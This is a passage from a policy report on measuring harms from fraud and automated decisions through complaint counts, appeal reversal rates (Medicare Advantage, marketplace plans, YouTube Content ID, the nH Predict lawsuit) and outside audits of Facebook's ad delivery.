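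Areas also differ in income, education, age, household size, unemployment and how urban they are. Raval therefore estimated how each characteristic affects an area's victim rate (β_V) and how it affects the complaint rate (β_C). A change of d in the characteristic then multiplies the complaint-to-victim ratio by:

exp((β_C − β_V) × d)

If a characteristic exposes people to more fraud and raises complaints in proportion, β_C equals β_V and the ratio does not change. The ratio falls by 61 per cent as an area's share of Black residents goes from 0 to 100 per cent, and by 43 per cent for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. By the same formula, an area where half the residents are Black has a ratio about 38 per cent lower than an otherwise similar area with no Black residents.

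The pattern held fairly well within individual companies. The ratio fell with the share of Black residents in all nine companies, significantly in six, and with the share of Hispanic residents in seven, significantly in five. The halved reporting rate that hid the harm to group G in the worked example is therefore close to what Raval measured in real frauds. But the data are for areas, not individuals, so they cannot prove that Black victims complained less often than white victims in the same zip code.

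### Reweighting the complaints

An analyst who knows the complaint-to-victim ratio for each kind of area can use it to correct the complaint counts. Raval gave each zip code a weight equal to its predicted victim rate divided by its predicted complaint rate, scaled so that the median zip code has a weight of 1. Multiplying an area's complaints by its weight gives an estimate of how many people suffered fraud there. The typical majority-Black zip code has a weight of 1.97, so one complaint from there counts as about two from the median zip code. In Los Angeles, parts of South Central and East LA have weights above 2, while Malibu and Santa Monica have weights below 1.

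Raval applied the weights to all fraud complaints in Sentinel for 2015, and the picture changed a great deal:

| Comparison | Complaints per head | Estimated victims per head |
|---|---|---|
| Areas almost 100% Black, against areas 0% Black | 30–40% higher | about 3.5 times as high |
| Areas almost 100% Hispanic, against areas 0% Hispanic | about 50% lower | about 10% higher |

Hispanic areas look like the safest in the country on the raw counts. The corrected figures agree better with surveys in which people say whether they have been defrauded. Those surveys show much higher rates of fraud among minorities.

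The correction assumes that people complain about all fraud as they complained about these nine companies. It may not work for other subjects. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, analysed 7.1 million Sentinel complaints from 2014 to 2018, without customer lists. After allowing for other characteristics, all-Black areas had only 7 per cent more fraud complaints per head than areas with no Black residents, but 513 per cent more complaints about credit bureaus and related firms. The gap also varied by agency, from 14 per cent at the FTC to 273 per cent at the CFPB.

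Credit reporting is the subject in this data closest to automated decisions, and its raw complaints already show a large excess from Black areas. Applying the fraud weights would roughly double that excess. This would make the estimate worse if people in those areas are more willing to complain about credit reports than about fraud, and only a list of people with wrong credit reports could show whether they are.

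### Why some victims stay silent

One possible explanation for the gap is that people may not notice the fraud or know where to complain. Raval tested this by separating the cases by size of loss, reasoning that anyone who has lost thousands of dollars knows it and has good reason to find out where to complain. If ignorance caused the gap, the gap should shrink in the large-loss cases. For Black areas it grew, from 52 per cent in small-loss cases to 80 per cent in large-loss cases. For Hispanic areas it fell from 76 to 47 per cent, so ignorance may partly explain the gap there, although the two sets of cases also involved different kinds of fraud.

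Distrust of government does not explain the gap well either. In the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, 24 per cent of white respondents agreed that they could trust most government administrators, against 26 per cent of Black and 31 per cent of Hispanic respondents. People who avoid the government could also complain to the private Better Business Bureaus, but the gap appears there too. The evidence is less clear than Raval's conclusion suggests, though. For Black areas, the ratio fell by 82 per cent for complaints to government but by 51 per cent for complaints to the bureaus. In the Ideal case, where both channels received many complaints, the figures were close, at 70 and 63 per cent.

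Raval found that the Hispanic gap was larger where fewer residents were immigrants, the opposite of what a language barrier should produce. The ratio fell by 57 per cent with the Hispanic share in areas where a tenth of the residents were born abroad, and rose by 52 per cent where half were. These estimates are imprecise because areas with many immigrants also tend to have many Hispanic residents, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

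The remaining explanation is trust in other people. In the same survey, 39 per cent of white respondents said most people can be trusted, compared with 16 per cent of Black and 17 per cent of Hispanic respondents. A complaint to an agency mostly helps strangers, so someone who feels shut out of society has little reason to make one. This argument is plausible, but Raval reaches it largely by eliminating the alternatives, and nobody asked the silent victims in the nine cases why they had not complained.

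The effect of time and trouble on whether people complain is easier to test, because the FTC changed how much complaining takes overnight, when it replaced its complaint website with ReportFraud on 22 October 2020. The old site took people through seven steps, asked for their story only at the sixth, and displayed an early notice that the FTC could not resolve individual complaints. The new site has two steps, starts with the story and has the slogan "Report to help fight fraud!" on its home page. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the change.

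Completed online complaints rose by 28 per cent. The number of visitors and the number of complaints made by phone or to other bodies did not change measurably, so the increase came from people who would otherwise have given up after reaching the site. More people also gave useful details. The share who gave their zip code rose by 9 percentage points, and the share who named the company rose by almost 6.

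Racial gaps did not close. Grosz and Raval estimated race from names and found an increase of 31 per cent for white, 34 per cent for Asian, 27 per cent for Black and 24 per cent for Latino complainants. When they also used location, the increase for Black complainants was 20 per cent. But the average reweighting factor of the complainants' areas rose by about 9 per cent, so somewhat more of the complaints came from places where people had tended not to complain. The texts also became easier to read by about one US school grade, which suggests that the new form brought in people who found the old one difficult.

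A better form therefore helps many people, but only those who already reach the website. It can also distort the complaint record. When the form was redesigned, complaints about telemarketing rose by an estimated 66 per cent and those about impostors by 53 per cent, although there was no reason to think that either kind of fraud had surged that day. An analyst watching for sudden rises without knowing about the redesign would have raised a false alarm.

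### Telling the seller, telling nobody, or leaving

Most people who complain about a fraud never contact a government agency. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45 per cent of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends. Thirty per cent complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12 per cent to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Less than 3 per cent complained to a government body, or 4.8 per cent counting the Better Business Bureaus.

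That is 48 people in 1,000, far above the 0.35 to 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims in Raval's small-loss cases. Some of the difference comes from complaints to local police that never reach Sentinel, and some probably comes from people who wrongly remember complaining. A survey also counts only victims who know that something happened, whereas Ideal's customer list also includes those who overlooked a $30 charge on a bank statement.

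Victims seem much more likely to complain when they can easily see the fraud. Of those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61 per cent complained to someone, as did 58 per cent of those who paid for something that never arrived. Fewer than 20 per cent of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair complained to anyone, and fewer than 1 per cent of the buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products told an agency or a Better Business Bureau. Many people cannot tell whether a repair was needed or whether a pill did anything. Losses also differ between these frauds, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with complaints depending on what people can judge for themselves.

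Anderson's surveys partly conflict with Raval's findings on race. In the surveys, Latino victims complained less, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. The surveys asked about complaints to anyone, including the seller, while Raval measured complaints to agencies and similar bodies. The groups may differ little in how readily they complain to a seller but much more in how readily they complain to an institution.

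People can also respond without complaining. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *voice* (complaining) from *exit* (taking one's business elsewhere), and mainly asked when people choose one over the other. Raval cites work by Gans and co-authors, who predicted more complaints where customers have fewer companies to choose from and found support for this in tweets to US airlines. A wrongly refused borrower who tries another lender has chosen exit, and the first lender doesn't learn of its mistake.

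People who depend on a state benefit cannot get it elsewhere, so their only option is to complain, but they may not do so. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has more than 20 million customers and received about 23,700 complaints in 2024–25, or 1.2 per 1,000. Outhwaite and Coulter (2026), in *Research examining customers' experiences of DWP's complaints process*, interviewed 20 people who had made a formal complaint and 20 who had only expressed dissatisfaction by phone. Many in the second group believed that they had complained formally. Those who managed to complain formally often had jobs that had taught them how to deal with institutions. One interviewee spent almost an hour filling in the online form, which then timed out and deleted everything. With 40 interviews, the study can show how complaints get lost but not how often. Still, it suggests that hassle is more than a minor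 obstacle for people with few resources.

### Do complaint counts track misconduct?

A regulator also wants to know whether the companies that draw the most complaints are the ones that behave worst. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, tested this on 118 large banks. For each bank, they divided the number of mortgage complaints up to 28 March 2013, when the CFPB first published such complaints, by the number of mortgages the bank had made in 2011. They then looked at the next five years, in which the CFPB took enforcement action over mortgages against 34 of the banks and obtained $3.9 billion in settlements.

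Banks with more complaints per mortgage faced more enforcement actions and paid more. Complaints explained about 10 per cent of the variation in the number of actions and 16 per cent of the variation in payments (correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.4). Complaints were therefore informative about misconduct, but a regulator that relied on them alone would have missed many of the banks it later penalised and suspected others without cause.

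The test is also partly circular because the CFPB uses complaints to decide where to look, so a bank with many complaints may face more enforcement partly because of them. A separate comparison avoids this problem by using customer satisfaction scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Among the 46 banks with a score, those with more complaints tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.4. However, unhappy customers are not proof of misconduct, and because both comparisons are between whole banks, they do not show whether complaints can identify one faulty rule inside a bank.

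Publishing the complaints reduced mortgage applications. For each standard deviation of additional complaints about a bank in a county, its mortgage applications there fell by about 10.5 per cent. The fall began in 2014, the year after publication, and was larger in counties with more high-school graduates and more competition between lenders. Small-business lending, which the complaints did not concern, showed no such change. After publication, complaint numbers at banks with many complaints returned to normal faster than before, and the drop in applications did not last, which is consistent with banks improving their service.

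Depositors also responded to published complaints. *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 700 banks, about 80 of them under CFPB supervision. Banks with published complaints lost deposits, especially uninsured ones, whose owners stand to lose money if a bank fails. These banks raised their interest rates to win deposits back. In Hirschman's terms, a few people's complaints (voice) led many others who had not complained to withdraw deposits (exit).

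Publishing complaints could also help applicants whom a bank might refuse. *Are the voices of customers louder when they are seen?* found that banks with more published complaints later approved a larger share of mortgage applications than other banks in the same county, especially in communities with poor access to finance. The effect was stronger for banks under closer regulatory scrutiny. Higher approval rates may mean fewer wrongful refusals or laxer lending, and the result does not show which.

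### Who gets relief

Companies pay money less often to people who complain from poorer areas and from areas with larger Black population shares. Haendler and Heimer, in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, analysed CFPB complaints from January 2014 to March 2020. Companies paid money in 4.21 per cent of complaints from the poorest fifth of areas and 6.26 per cent from the richest fifth, and all the income groups had filed about the same number of complaints. Companies paid in 3.95 per cent of complaints from the areas with the largest Black population share and 5.92 per cent from the areas with the smallest.

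In that earlier study they found no large differences in how well people wrote their complaints or how often they mentioned refunds. They attributed the gap mainly to politics, because it was almost absent under the Obama administration and grew under the first Trump administration. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) used confidential CFPB records on nearly two million complaints and reached a different explanation. People with higher incomes and more education more often asked explicitly for a refund, alleged fraud and attached documents, and companies responded to these features. A successful complaint paid $1,470 on average. When the CFPB reviewed companies' responses and sent them confidential reports on the deficiencies, payments rose, but richer and better-educated complainants gained the most.

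Counting only complaints that led to payment filters out mistaken ones, but it can also worsen under-reporting and hide more real errors. Suppose that victims in one group complain half as often as others, as in Raval's majority-Black areas, and receive payment two thirds as often when they do. A count of all complaints would include half as many of their cases as it would for an equally wronged group without these gaps, and the filtered count would include only a third as many.

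### How far this carries over to automated decisions

Nobody appears to have matched a list of people wronged by an automated decision with the complaints they made, so there is no direct counterpart to Raval's figures. The nearest recent evidence comes from a much later stage, when people have gone to court. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 court cases over algorithmic decisions and found that the main obstacle in 126 of them was access to evidence. Opacity, meaning that the person did not know why the system had decided as it did, was the main obstacle in only 7 per cent. The sample excludes people who never reached court, including any whom opacity stopped at the outset.

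The low reporting rates probably carry over to AI decisions, at least for small harms. A person who misses a $40 discount has as little reason to complain as a person who loses $40. A refused applicant learns of the refusal from a letter, whereas Ideal's victims had to spot the charge on a bank statement. But a victim who spots the charge knows at once that it is wrong, while the applicant has to guess whether the refusal was. In that respect a refused loan is more like the fraudulent computer repair than the parcel that never came.

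The racial gap is harder to generalize. If low social trust causes it, the gap should appear wherever people complain to institutions, including about software. But the many credit-bureau complaints from Black areas suggest that subject and channel can change the pattern entirely. A developer who used the 61 per cent figure to adjust complaint data for a lending model would be guessing.

The largest difference is that every customer of a fraudulent company was a victim, whereas a lender may have been right to refuse some of its rejected applicants. When a court or regulator finds that a specific rule was unlawful, however, the decider's own records identify everyone to whom the rule applied. The Finnish lender, for example, could have searched its files for applicants who had lost points for their sex or mother tongue and counted how many had complained. A regulator that ordered this count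 with each correction would gradually collect figures on automated decisions like those from the nine frauds on consumer scams.

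## Appeal records: how often decisions are contested and reversed

An appeal ends in a second decision on the same case, whereas most complaints leave open whether the complainant was right. An organisation that records its appeals therefore knows how many of its refusals people contested and how many it reversed. Both numbers are published for some large systems. These figures cover far more cases than Raval's nine frauds, but they come without a list of victims, which limits the conclusions they support.

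### Prior authorization in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, a system of private plans that the government largely pays for. Almost all of these members need *prior authorization* for some treatments, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before the patient receives it. Some insurers use AI to help review these requests.

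*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026) gives the latest figures. KFF, a US health policy organisation, analysed data that insurers must submit to the government. In 2024 insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, and this share has been above 80 per cent every year since 2019.

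Insurers reverse about four in five of the refusals that people appeal, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. The same rate therefore can't be assumed for all refusals, which would make 3.3 million a year wrong. A patient with a strong case, a determined doctor or a great deal at stake is more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody contests may be sounder than the others. Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appeal 115, and the insurers reverse 93 and uphold 22. The table shows three very different situations that could produce these figures. A "reversible" refusal is one that the insurer would take back if someone appealed.

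| Reversible refusals per 1,000 | Share of reversible refusals appealed | Share of other refusals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 19% | 4.4% |
| 807 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

In the first row, almost everyone with a good case appeals, and the appeal system works very well. In the last row, people appeal with no idea whether they have a good case, and nearly nine in ten of the refusals the system would reverse are never appealed. Someone who sees only the appeal figures cannot tell the two situations apart.

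If people cannot judge a decision at all and appeal more or less at random, the appealed cases are a fair sample, so the reversal rate applies to all refusals. As people get better at picking out wrongful refusals, the reversal rate rises further above the true share of refusals that are wrongful. A reversal rate that falls over the years may therefore mean that the system makes fewer mistakes or that people have become worse at spotting them.

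### The minimum that appeals can prove

What the figures do prove is a minimum. Multiplying the appealed share by the reversed share gives the share of all refusals that appeals undid:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

Insurers reversed 9.3 per cent of their refusals on appeal, or about 380,000 of the 4.1 million. The reversible share is higher, because some of the refusals that nobody appealed would also have been reversed. Only 2.2 per cent of refusals are known to have been upheld on appeal, so the reversible share could in theory be as high as 97.8 per cent. The range from 9.3 to 97.8 per cent is too wide to be of much use, and data on more requests would not narrow it.

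This minimum is for reversed refusals, and the minimum for errors could be lower. KFF points out that a reversal may mean that the first request lacked the required documents. If a doctor requests a stay in a rehabilitation clinic but leaves out the therapist's notes, the insurer may be right to refuse and also right to approve once the notes arrive. Insurers may also give way to avoid a dispute. In the Wisconsin study that Littwin discusses, the regulator thought the companies were at fault in only about 45 per cent of the cases they adjusted. If the same proportion held for Medicare Advantage, the minimum would drop from 9.3 to 4.2 per cent. A study of insurance complaints from 1974 can't establish the real proportion for Medicare Advantage, but it shows that the correction could be large.

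Missing paperwork can result from a systematic error. If an insurer's form doesn't include a request for the therapist's notes, or its software can't read the format most clinics use, the same refusal will recur until someone changes the form or the software. An insurer could separate reversals that followed new paperwork from reversals of the same file by recording whether the file changed between the two decisions.

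Refusal rates alone are a poor basis for comparing insurers, because some receive far more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth Group refused 12.8 per cent of requests, the highest share among the large insurers, and Elevance refused 4.2 per cent, the lowest. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so each refused about 13 requests per 100 members. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a refusal rate of 12.3 per cent, refused about 36 per 100. It also reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals that members appealed, the highest share of any insurer. A regulator could reasonably start by examining Centene, though its figures could also result from providers sending in incomplete requests.

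### Marketplace plans

Appeals are much rarer in the plans that Americans under 65 buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims for payment after treatment. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their own networks, 19 per cent of the total, and refusal rates for individual insurers ranged from 3 to 36 per cent. Members appealed about 263,000 refusals, or 0.3 per cent. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 per cent of the refusals appealed, although its published counts give 63 per cent.

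On those counts, appeals reversed about 97,000 refusals, roughly one in 900. The marketplace minimum is therefore about an eightieth of the Medicare Advantage one, but this doesn't show that marketplace insurers make fewer mistakes. A refused Medicare Advantage authorization may stop a treatment, while a refused marketplace claim leaves someone with a bill for treatment already given. Providers can also correct and resubmit a marketplace claim, and if the insurer then pays, the claim no longer counts as a refusal, so many errors probably disappear from the record.

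Members who lose an appeal to their insurer can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer. At least 5,881 marketplace appeals reached an independent reviewer, about 4 per cent of those in which the insurer had upheld its denial. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 per cent of marketplace members knew that they might have this right. Small counts are withheld from the data to protect privacy, so KFF could not calculate how often independent reviewers disagreed with insurers, which would be the best indicator of the quality of the insurers' own reviews.

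### The nH Predict lawsuit

Two well-known appeal figures come from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The families of two deceased patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and more plaintiffs joined later. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgement, knew it had "a 90% error rate", and relied on only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealing.

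The 90 per cent is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The plaintiffs plead it "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet shown it. Even Potter (2026), a prominent critic of insurers, makes the same point about the figure's source in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The 0.2 per cent comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021, a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage as a whole, 11.5 per cent of refusals were appealed in 2024. Even if both numbers were right, they would show only that appeals reversed 0.18 per cent of refusals.

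The plaintiffs also allege that patients and doctors who asked for their nH Predict reports were told the information was proprietary, and that after a successful appeal the company immediately requested new medical records so it could begin the process again. If this is true, a patient could win repeatedly without the rule behind the refusals changing. UnitedHealth Group denies all of this, along with both figures, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. It accepts that independent organisations can overturn its refusals in individual cases.

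No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, made the decisions or whether the refusals were wrong. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both concern UnitedHealth's written statement that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, and how the company's AI Review Board assessed it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules and source code. The court explicitly deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to decide coverage.

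The order also cites a 2024 Senate staff investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court used this finding to explain why older documents were relevant, and did not find that the tool had caused the increase. But the increase is a better warning sign than the 90 per cent figure, because it covers all refusals, not just the few that people contested.

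The case is still far from a verdict. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the target for being ready for trial. A later *Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), dated 1 September, gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps.

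Patients in this dispute may be unable to assess a statistical prediction of their recovery, but unlike refused borrowers, they have a doctor who can. That doctor has examined them and has usually ordered the care that the insurer refused. This may be part of why Medicare Advantage members appeal as often as they do.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

Online platforms make automated decisions on a much larger scale. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with material that approved rightsholders have registered. If they match, the rightsholder can block the video or take its advertising income. According to *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, from the copyright news site TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 0.54 per cent of the automated claims that year, or about 12 million. More than 65 per cent of disputes ended in the uploader's favour, so at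 least about 0.35 per cent of claims, or between seven and eight million, were undone. Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reports that claims rose by 14 per cent, while disputes remained rare and uploaders still won most of them.

A won dispute is weak evidence of who was right, however, because no neutral person judges it. YouTube's 2021 blog post *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the rightsholder has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the rightsholder does nothing, the claim expires and the uploader wins. Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 counts both released and expired claims as wins for uploaders, without giving separate figures. A music company with too few staff to answer disputes would lose them all, including those over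 obvious copies. A company could also uphold every claim, and its mistakes would be counted as correct decisions.

Claims made by hand drew disputes 1.13 per cent of the time, twice the rate for automated claims. Rightsholders probably make manual claims mostly where the software found no match, and those cases are likely to be harder, so the difference does not show that the software is more accurate than people. Comparing their accuracy would require people and software to judge the same videos.

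YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works. The EFF, a US digital rights organisation, objected to this in 2021, when uploaders were winning 60 per cent of disputes. It argued that creators cannot show their anger by leaving, because they have nowhere comparable to go. In Hirschman's terms, they have no exit and few use their voice. Uploaders know what is in their own videos and can often tell when a claim is absurd, yet few dispute one. This suggests that being able to judge a decision does not by itself lead people to appeal.

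### Platform appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act fills some of the gaps in YouTube's figures. A platform must accept appeals against its moderation decisions for at least six months, free of charge, and may not decide them by software alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. That body's decisions do not bind the platform, but they are better evidence of whether the platform made an error than the absence of a complaint. The platform must report how many disputes went to such bodies, how they ended, and how often it carried out the result.

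The Act also requires platforms to publish the number of appeals and reversals, along with indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may err. They must also send the reasons for each removal or restriction to a public database, which shows how many decisions there were of each type. Someone who sees many reversals for one type of post can therefore check whether the platform simply restricts many such posts. The CFPB's complaint figures don't allow this check. Users still choose which decisions to appeal and which to take to an outside body, so the disputes that reach an outside body have been self-selected twice.

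### How appeal records could detect systematic errors

The most direct remedy for self-selection is to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Let *a* be the share of refusals appealed, *r* the share of those reversed, and *s* the share of the unappealed refusals that reviewers find to be wrong. The share of all refusals that should not have stood is then:

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

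If every reversal corrected an error, the Medicare Advantage figures put the share of all refusals that were wrong at 0.093 + 0.885 × *s*, where *s* is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. With *s* unknown, the total could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 per cent. If reviewers read 400 unappealed refusals and found 20 of them wrong, *s* would be 5 per cent and the total 13.7 per cent, give or take about 2 points.

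For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Thirteen per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That was about twice the minimum error rate implied by appeals, which overturned a little over 6 per cent of all refusals in 2019. It was also far below the 80 per cent reversal rate among refusals that were appealed. The measures differ somewhat, since an appeal can succeed on new documents. Some insurers had applied criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Reviewers found this systematic error by reading files, whether or not patients had noticed anything wrong.

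Publishing reversals by type of case would also help, because an average can bury a serious fault. Suppose that nursing home stays make up 5 per cent of an insurer's refusals, and that it reverses 100 per cent of appeals about them and 80 per cent of all others. If people appeal both kinds equally often, the overall reversal rate is 81 per cent, and nobody would notice the difference. The US government has published a breakdown for the traditional, publicly run part of Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services. KFF gives these figures for 2022:

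| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals undone on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Some medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| All three | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

Appeals about equipment such as wheelchairs succeeded more than twice as often as the average appeal, but very few people made them. Because most of those few appeals succeeded, unappealed equipment refusals would be a good first sample for a regulator looking for hidden errors.

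Medicare Advantage has no such breakdown yet. The federal agency that runs Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Since 2026, insurers have also had to publish the share of requests they approved after an appeal. State regulators are ahead in some respects. Vermont publishes refusals separately for mental health, addiction treatment and prescription drugs. Regulators in nearly every state receive uniform data on refusals and appeals to help them monitor insurers, although the public does not see the full figures. The federal government has so far not used its marketplace data to oversee insurers, according to KFF.

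Collecting reversals does not correct the rule that produced the refusals. Some insurers and Medicare use past decisions to exempt providers from prior authorization if reviewers have approved nearly all their earlier requests. UnitedHealth calls its scheme "gold card", and Medicare's version for equipment suppliers can require an approval rate of at least 90 per cent. These schemes spare reliable providers a pointless review, but they do not help patients whose doctors get many refusals because the criteria are wrong, since those refusals keep the doctors out of the scheme.

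An insurer could instead retrain its software on the final outcomes, but the software would then treat the 88.5 per cent of refusals that nobody appealed as correct. If one group of patients appeals half as often as another, its wrongful refusals would produce half as many corrections, and the software would improve faster for the group that already appeals more. Random reviews of unappealed cases would reduce this bias too, provided that the results were weighted in the training data to represent all the unreviewed cases.

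Members of Congress have proposed penalties for insurers whose refusals are overturned too often on appeal. This would give insurers a reason to fix bad criteria, but they could also lower their reversal rate by rejecting more appeals. A penalty based on the findings of independent reviewers would be harder to evade.

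## Outside audits: harms that affected people cannot perceive

People appeal when they receive a refusal they dislike, but some automated decisions harm people without giving them anything to appeal. They may not know that a decision was made, or they may know the outcome but cannot see that the system treated similar people better. A patient who knows about a refusal but cannot tell whether it was justified has a different problem.

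| Decision | What the affected person sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A platform shows a job advert mostly to men | Nothing | That the advert existed |
| Hospital software does not flag a patient for extra care | Ordinary care, as before | That a healthier patient got the place |
| A screening tool ranks a résumé low | A rejection, or silence | How it ranked equally good applicants |
| A lender sets a personal interest rate | One rate | The rates of borrowers who were no safer |

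People who never see the advert or hear of the care programme cannot complain, because they never learn of the decision. Rejected applicants and overcharged borrowers do learn of it, but most have no reason to think that the outcome was wrong.

### One person sees one outcome

Discrimination is a difference between people's outcomes, and each person sees only their own. Suppose a screening tool recommends 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant learns very little about whether the tool is biased, because it rejects 58 per cent of Black applicants and a fair tool that treated everyone like the white applicants would still reject 40 per cent. If she had thought a biased tool and a fair one equally likely, the rejection should raise her estimate that the tool is biased only from 50 to 59 per cent. An auditor with the records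 of about 120 applicants from each group would have a four in five chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary significance test.

Outside auditors can get this comparison by submitting test cases that differ in one respect or by obtaining records of how a system treated many people. Two audits from 2019 show how each method works.

### Job and housing adverts on Facebook

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought adverts on Facebook to find out who would see them. An advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an advert, and the platform then decides which of them do, partly by predicting who will respond. The researchers kept the audience, bidding strategy and timing the same and changed only the advert and the page it linked to, so any difference in who saw the adverts came from the platform's delivery system.

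They advertised eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, using five different images for each. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so they built the target audience from public voter records in a way that let them estimate it. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white. Those for janitors reached an audience over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. The audiences for housing adverts differed less, ranging from 51 to 72 per cent Black.

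The skew did not depend on how viewers reacted. In another test, the researchers made pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the pictures stereotypically associated with men reached an audience about 60 per cent male, compared with about 45 per cent for those associated with women. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and using the results to choose the audience.

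Before this study, Facebook had responded to a lawsuit from the US housing department by claiming that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part in discrimination. Users could hardly have supplied any, because a woman who would have liked a lumber job would not know that she had not been shown an advert for one, and the employer did not know that Facebook was withholding it from her. The audit cost over $8,500 in adverts. It covered only adverts the researchers placed themselves, so it could not show how skewed housing or job adverts were in general.

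Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a federal case over its housing adverts in June 2022. The case grew out of a complaint that the housing department itself initiated, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the bids for a housing advert while it runs so that the mix of people who see it is closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

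Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and declared one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They estimated what share of views would have to move between groups for the actual audience to match the eligible audience. For race, this share was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it.

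Adverts under the system reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 per cent more. In most of the comparisons the researchers broke down by group, the system narrowed the gap by showing the advert to fewer people in both groups. The settlement counts views rather than viewers, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

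Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it had much less effect. Without the system, a hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black. That share was 43 to 44 per cent when the researchers declared the advert as housing, but 55 to 60 per cent when they declared it as a job or credit advert.

Tests of job adverts have since led to rulings in Europe. Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job adverts and found that 96 per cent of the people who saw one for mechanics were men, and 95 per cent of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. Its tests in six countries led to four complaints by Dutch and French rights groups, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's algorithm indirectly discriminated by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law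 firm, says the tests were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute.

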